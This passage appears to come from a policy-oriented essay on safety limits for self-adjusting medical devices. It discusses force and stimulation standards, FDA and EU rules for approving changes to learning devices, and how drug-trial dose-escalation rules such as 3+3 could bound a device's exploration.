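The best-known force limits in safety standards were written for factories. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, permits a sustained force of up to 130 newtons on the lower leg and 220 newtons on the thigh or knee. Its pressure limits are the 75th percentile of values recorded in tests on 100 healthy adults, who indicated when the pressure began to hurt. Taken literally, this means about three quarters of the volunteers began to feel pain at or below the permitted pressure.

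These limits concern a worker who is bumped or briefly trapped, whereas a cuff presses and rubs for half an hour, often on skin with poor circulation. Bessler and colleagues write that nobody has yet defined safe ranges for the forces of robotic gait training. One reason is that sideways force on the skin is hard to measure. Accurate load cells are bulky and expensive, while humidity and the curve of the limb affect the thin sensors that fit under a cuff.

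For stimulators, the standard IEC 60601-2-10 limits the energy of a short pulse to 300 millijoules, measured with a resistance of 500 ohms. The energy is

E = I²Rt

where I is the current, R the resistance and t the duration of the pulse. One of the people Flodin and colleagues stimulated could tolerate no more than 36 mA. A pulse of 36 mA lasting 300 microseconds has an energy of 0.036² × 500 × 0.0003 = 0.00019 joules, or 0.19 millijoules. This is more than a thousand times below the limit. The standard protects people from dangerous shocks, which is its purpose, but it provides no help in finding the current at which a particular person wants to stop.

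A limit low enough to suit everyone would make the treatment useless. A cap just under 10 mA would have prevented discomfort for everyone in that experiment, but nobody reached the target force below about 30 mA. A population limit therefore works best as a maximum that the program may never exceed, with a lower limit set for each person.

### Approving changes in advance

Medical device law traditionally assumes that the device in use is the same as the one approved. A manufacturer that wants to make a significant change has to apply again, which is impossible for a device that changes every few minutes. In the US, the manufacturer can instead describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA approves along with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), the current guidance for devices that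 use AI, recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects on safety and performance.

The FDA first issued the guidance in final form in December 2024. In that version, it says it will consider plans for changes that software makes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" around them. It also allows changes to differ between patients if the plan explains which local conditions justify a change. Updates may be continuous or as infrequent as once a year. But the FDA wants only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, and all of them must keep the device within its intended use. It also asks whether the manufacturer has criteria for returning a device to an earlier version.

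A plan for a grip stimulator might let the program adjust the current for each patient between 0 and 14 mA, in steps of no more than 1 mA. After any report of pain, the program would return to the last comfortable setting. If the FDA had already reviewed the search procedure and the range as part of the original device, choosing a current within that range might not count as a change. A plan is needed when the learning changes something that would otherwise require a new application, such as the search procedure or the maximum current.

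Exploration fits badly with the testing the FDA expects. The agency wants acceptance criteria that show a change is safe and effective, and in its examples, manufacturers retrain a model, test it on new data and then release it. A learning stimulator, however, tests whether 12 mA hurts a particular patient by delivering 12 mA to that patient. The manufacturer can test the search procedure on many people beforehand, but it cannot test the result for the next patient. Approving such a device would mean deciding how many bad trials the procedure may cause and how severe they may be, and the guidance gives no number for either.

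The rules are still developing. The FDA aims to finalise in fiscal 2027 broader guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, which covers all medical software, whether or not it uses AI. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) notes that the IMDRF principles too assume the intended use will stay the same.

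In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires the manufacturer of a high-risk device to get approval for changes that could affect safety or performance from its notified body, the independent organisation that certified the device. Under the AI Act, when a high-risk system continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not trigger a new assessment under that law. This rule is close to the American approach, and under both it is unclear how to document a safety limit that nobody knows yet.

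The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements in 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems is now December 2, 2027, with a second deadline in August 2028. Under the Act as published in 2024, AI in medical devices that need outside certification belongs to the group with the later deadline. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), also shows the law taking full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments were more cosmetic than real and mainly delayed the requirements. Until then, a learning exoskeleton in Europe still has to satisfy the Medical Device Regulation.

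### How drug trials search for an unknown limit

Doctors testing a new drug in people for the first time also don't know the highest safe dose. Cancer trials have long used a rule called 3+3. Doctors give the drug to small groups of patients in turn, and decide whether to raise the dose for the next group by counting dose-limiting toxicities, which are side effects severe enough to rule out a higher dose.

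1. Give three patients the lowest dose and wait for a set period, often three or four weeks.
2. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, give the next three patients the next dose.
3. If one has a toxicity, give three more patients the same dose. Move up only if none of these three has one.
4. If two or more patients at a dose have a toxicity, stop. The recommended dose is normally the one below.

Suppose one of the first three patients at 20 mg has a severe reaction. The doctors treat three more at 20 mg, and all three are well, so the next three get 30 mg. Two of them have severe reactions. The doctors stop the trial and recommend 20 mg, after three of the nine patients have had severe reactions.

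If the true chance of a toxicity at some dose is p, the probability that the trial moves on to a higher dose is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

The first term is the chance that none of three patients has a toxicity. The second is the chance that exactly one does and that none of the next three does.

| True chance of a toxicity | Chance that the trial raises the dose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
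| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

If a dose seriously harms three patients in ten, the trial still has an even chance of moving to a higher dose. The toxicity rate at the recommended dose is also uncertain. If one patient in six has a toxic reaction, the observed rate is 17%, but the 95% upper confidence limit is 58%.

Doctors accept this much harm in such trials because the participants usually have advanced cancer and few other treatments left. They accept far less in trials with healthy volunteers, where they may stop raising the dose at the first sign of a moderate side effect. Doctors also learned the importance of waiting between participants from a 2006 trial in London, in which six healthy men received the antibody TGN1412 about ten minutes apart. All six had received their doses by the time the first man became ill, and all six suffered organ failure. European guidance now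 recommends giving a new drug to one person first and observing them before treating the rest of the group.

An independent ethics committee reviews the plan before the trial begins. Each participant gives written consent after learning the known risks and how much remains unknown, and may leave at any time without giving a reason. The trial doctor can stop treating a participant, and the sponsor, the ethics committee or the regulator can halt the whole trial. Many trials have a separate safety board that reviews the results before each increase in dose.

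### Applying the model to learning devices

Dose escalation is attractive because it makes people decide in advance how much harm is acceptable and what will stop the search. Most of the exoskeleton trials had no such published rule. The TGN1412 case also suggests a waiting period long enough for the slowest harm to appear. For example, a program that adjusts a cuff should probably wait until someone has inspected the skin.

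Researchers could use the same steps to decide how much freedom a program gets. For the first three wearers, the controller might be allowed to change the assistance by only 5%. If none of them stumbled or developed a sore, the limit would rise to 10% for the next three. Independent reviewers would have time to assess safety between the groups. Researchers would also get a count of the people harmed, which learning trials have so far mostly left out.

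The rule is much less suitable for finding one person's limit. It searches for a dose that most people can tolerate, whereas a learning device is meant to fit the individual. The rule also works only if danger always rises with the quantity being adjusted. This is true of electric current but not of gait, since a step can be unsafe because it is too short or too long.

Speed is another obstacle. A drug trial may have five or six dose increases in a year, each preceded by a meeting. A powered knee can change its settings every four strides, so the stopping rule has to run in software, and the people responsible for the rule can only review its decisions afterwards. An exoskeleton also cannot safely shut down in mid-stride, so if a participant exercises the right to withdraw while walking, the device needs a way to finish the step first.

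The accepted level of harm transfers least well. Someone relearning to walk after a stroke can usually continue with a therapist and an ordinary brace, so a one-in-six chance of severe injury would be indefensible. Trials in healthy volunteers are a better guide, although patients could reasonably accept somewhat more discomfort because, unlike the volunteers, they might benefit.

Statisticians object to 3+3 because it leaves most of the data unused. The continual reassessment method, published by O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher in 1990, instead fits a curve of toxicity against dose and updates it as results come in. It resembles Bayesian optimisation, but it is designed to find the dose at which a chosen share of patients, often around a quarter, will have a toxicity, whereas SafeOpt is designed never to cross the limit. A stimulator designer could use the method with a small chance of mild discomfort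 as the target, but would still need an approach as cautious as SafeOpt for burns and seizures.

Consent is harder to obtain for a learning device because nobody can list the settings it will try. A participant can agree to a range of settings, a largest step between them and a maximum number of trials per session, and can know which harms the program does and doesn't measure. But that agreement may soon be out of date. After a drug trial ends, doctors prescribe a fixed dose, whereas a device that keeps learning at home continues the experiment for as long as the person wears it, while their body and tolerance change. The wearer should at least be able to turn off the learning and keep using the device. The FDA asks manufacturers whether users can opt out of an update, but lets the manufacturers decide whether to allow it.
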